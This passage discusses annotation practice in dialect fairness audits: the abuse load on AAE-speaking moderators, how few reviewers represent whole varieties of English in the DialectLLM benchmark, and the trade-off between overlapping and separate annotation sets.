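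If a platform sends every flagged AAE post to its few AAE-speaking moderators, they will read most of the abuse in that dialect, much of it aimed at people like them. Colleagues in the same job who don't speak AAE will see a more ordinary mix of posts. A fair arrangement would limit how much abuse anyone reads in a day, let reviewers skip a post without giving a reason, and pay for knowledge of the dialect as a skill. Abusive test items add to the abuse reviewers read, so an auditor should use no more of them than the sample size requires.

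When there are few reviewers, each one also has to represent many other speakers. *DialectLLM* used three people each for Irish, Scottish, Indian, Philippine and Nigerian English, and one linguist each for Canadian, Australian, British and standard American English. They were told to judge general usage in their country, not their own. That makes sense for grammar, where all three reviewers agreed on whether a feature was present in 82.1% of cases, but much less sense for offence, because one person would have to guess what millions of others feel.

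A project with four speakers can have them all judge the same 400 texts, or have each judge a different 400 and cover 1,600. The team behind the reasoning problems argued that giving each speaker different texts captures about as much of the variety among speakers as having them all judge the same ones. But then only one person judges each text, so the project can't tell whether the other three would have disagreed.
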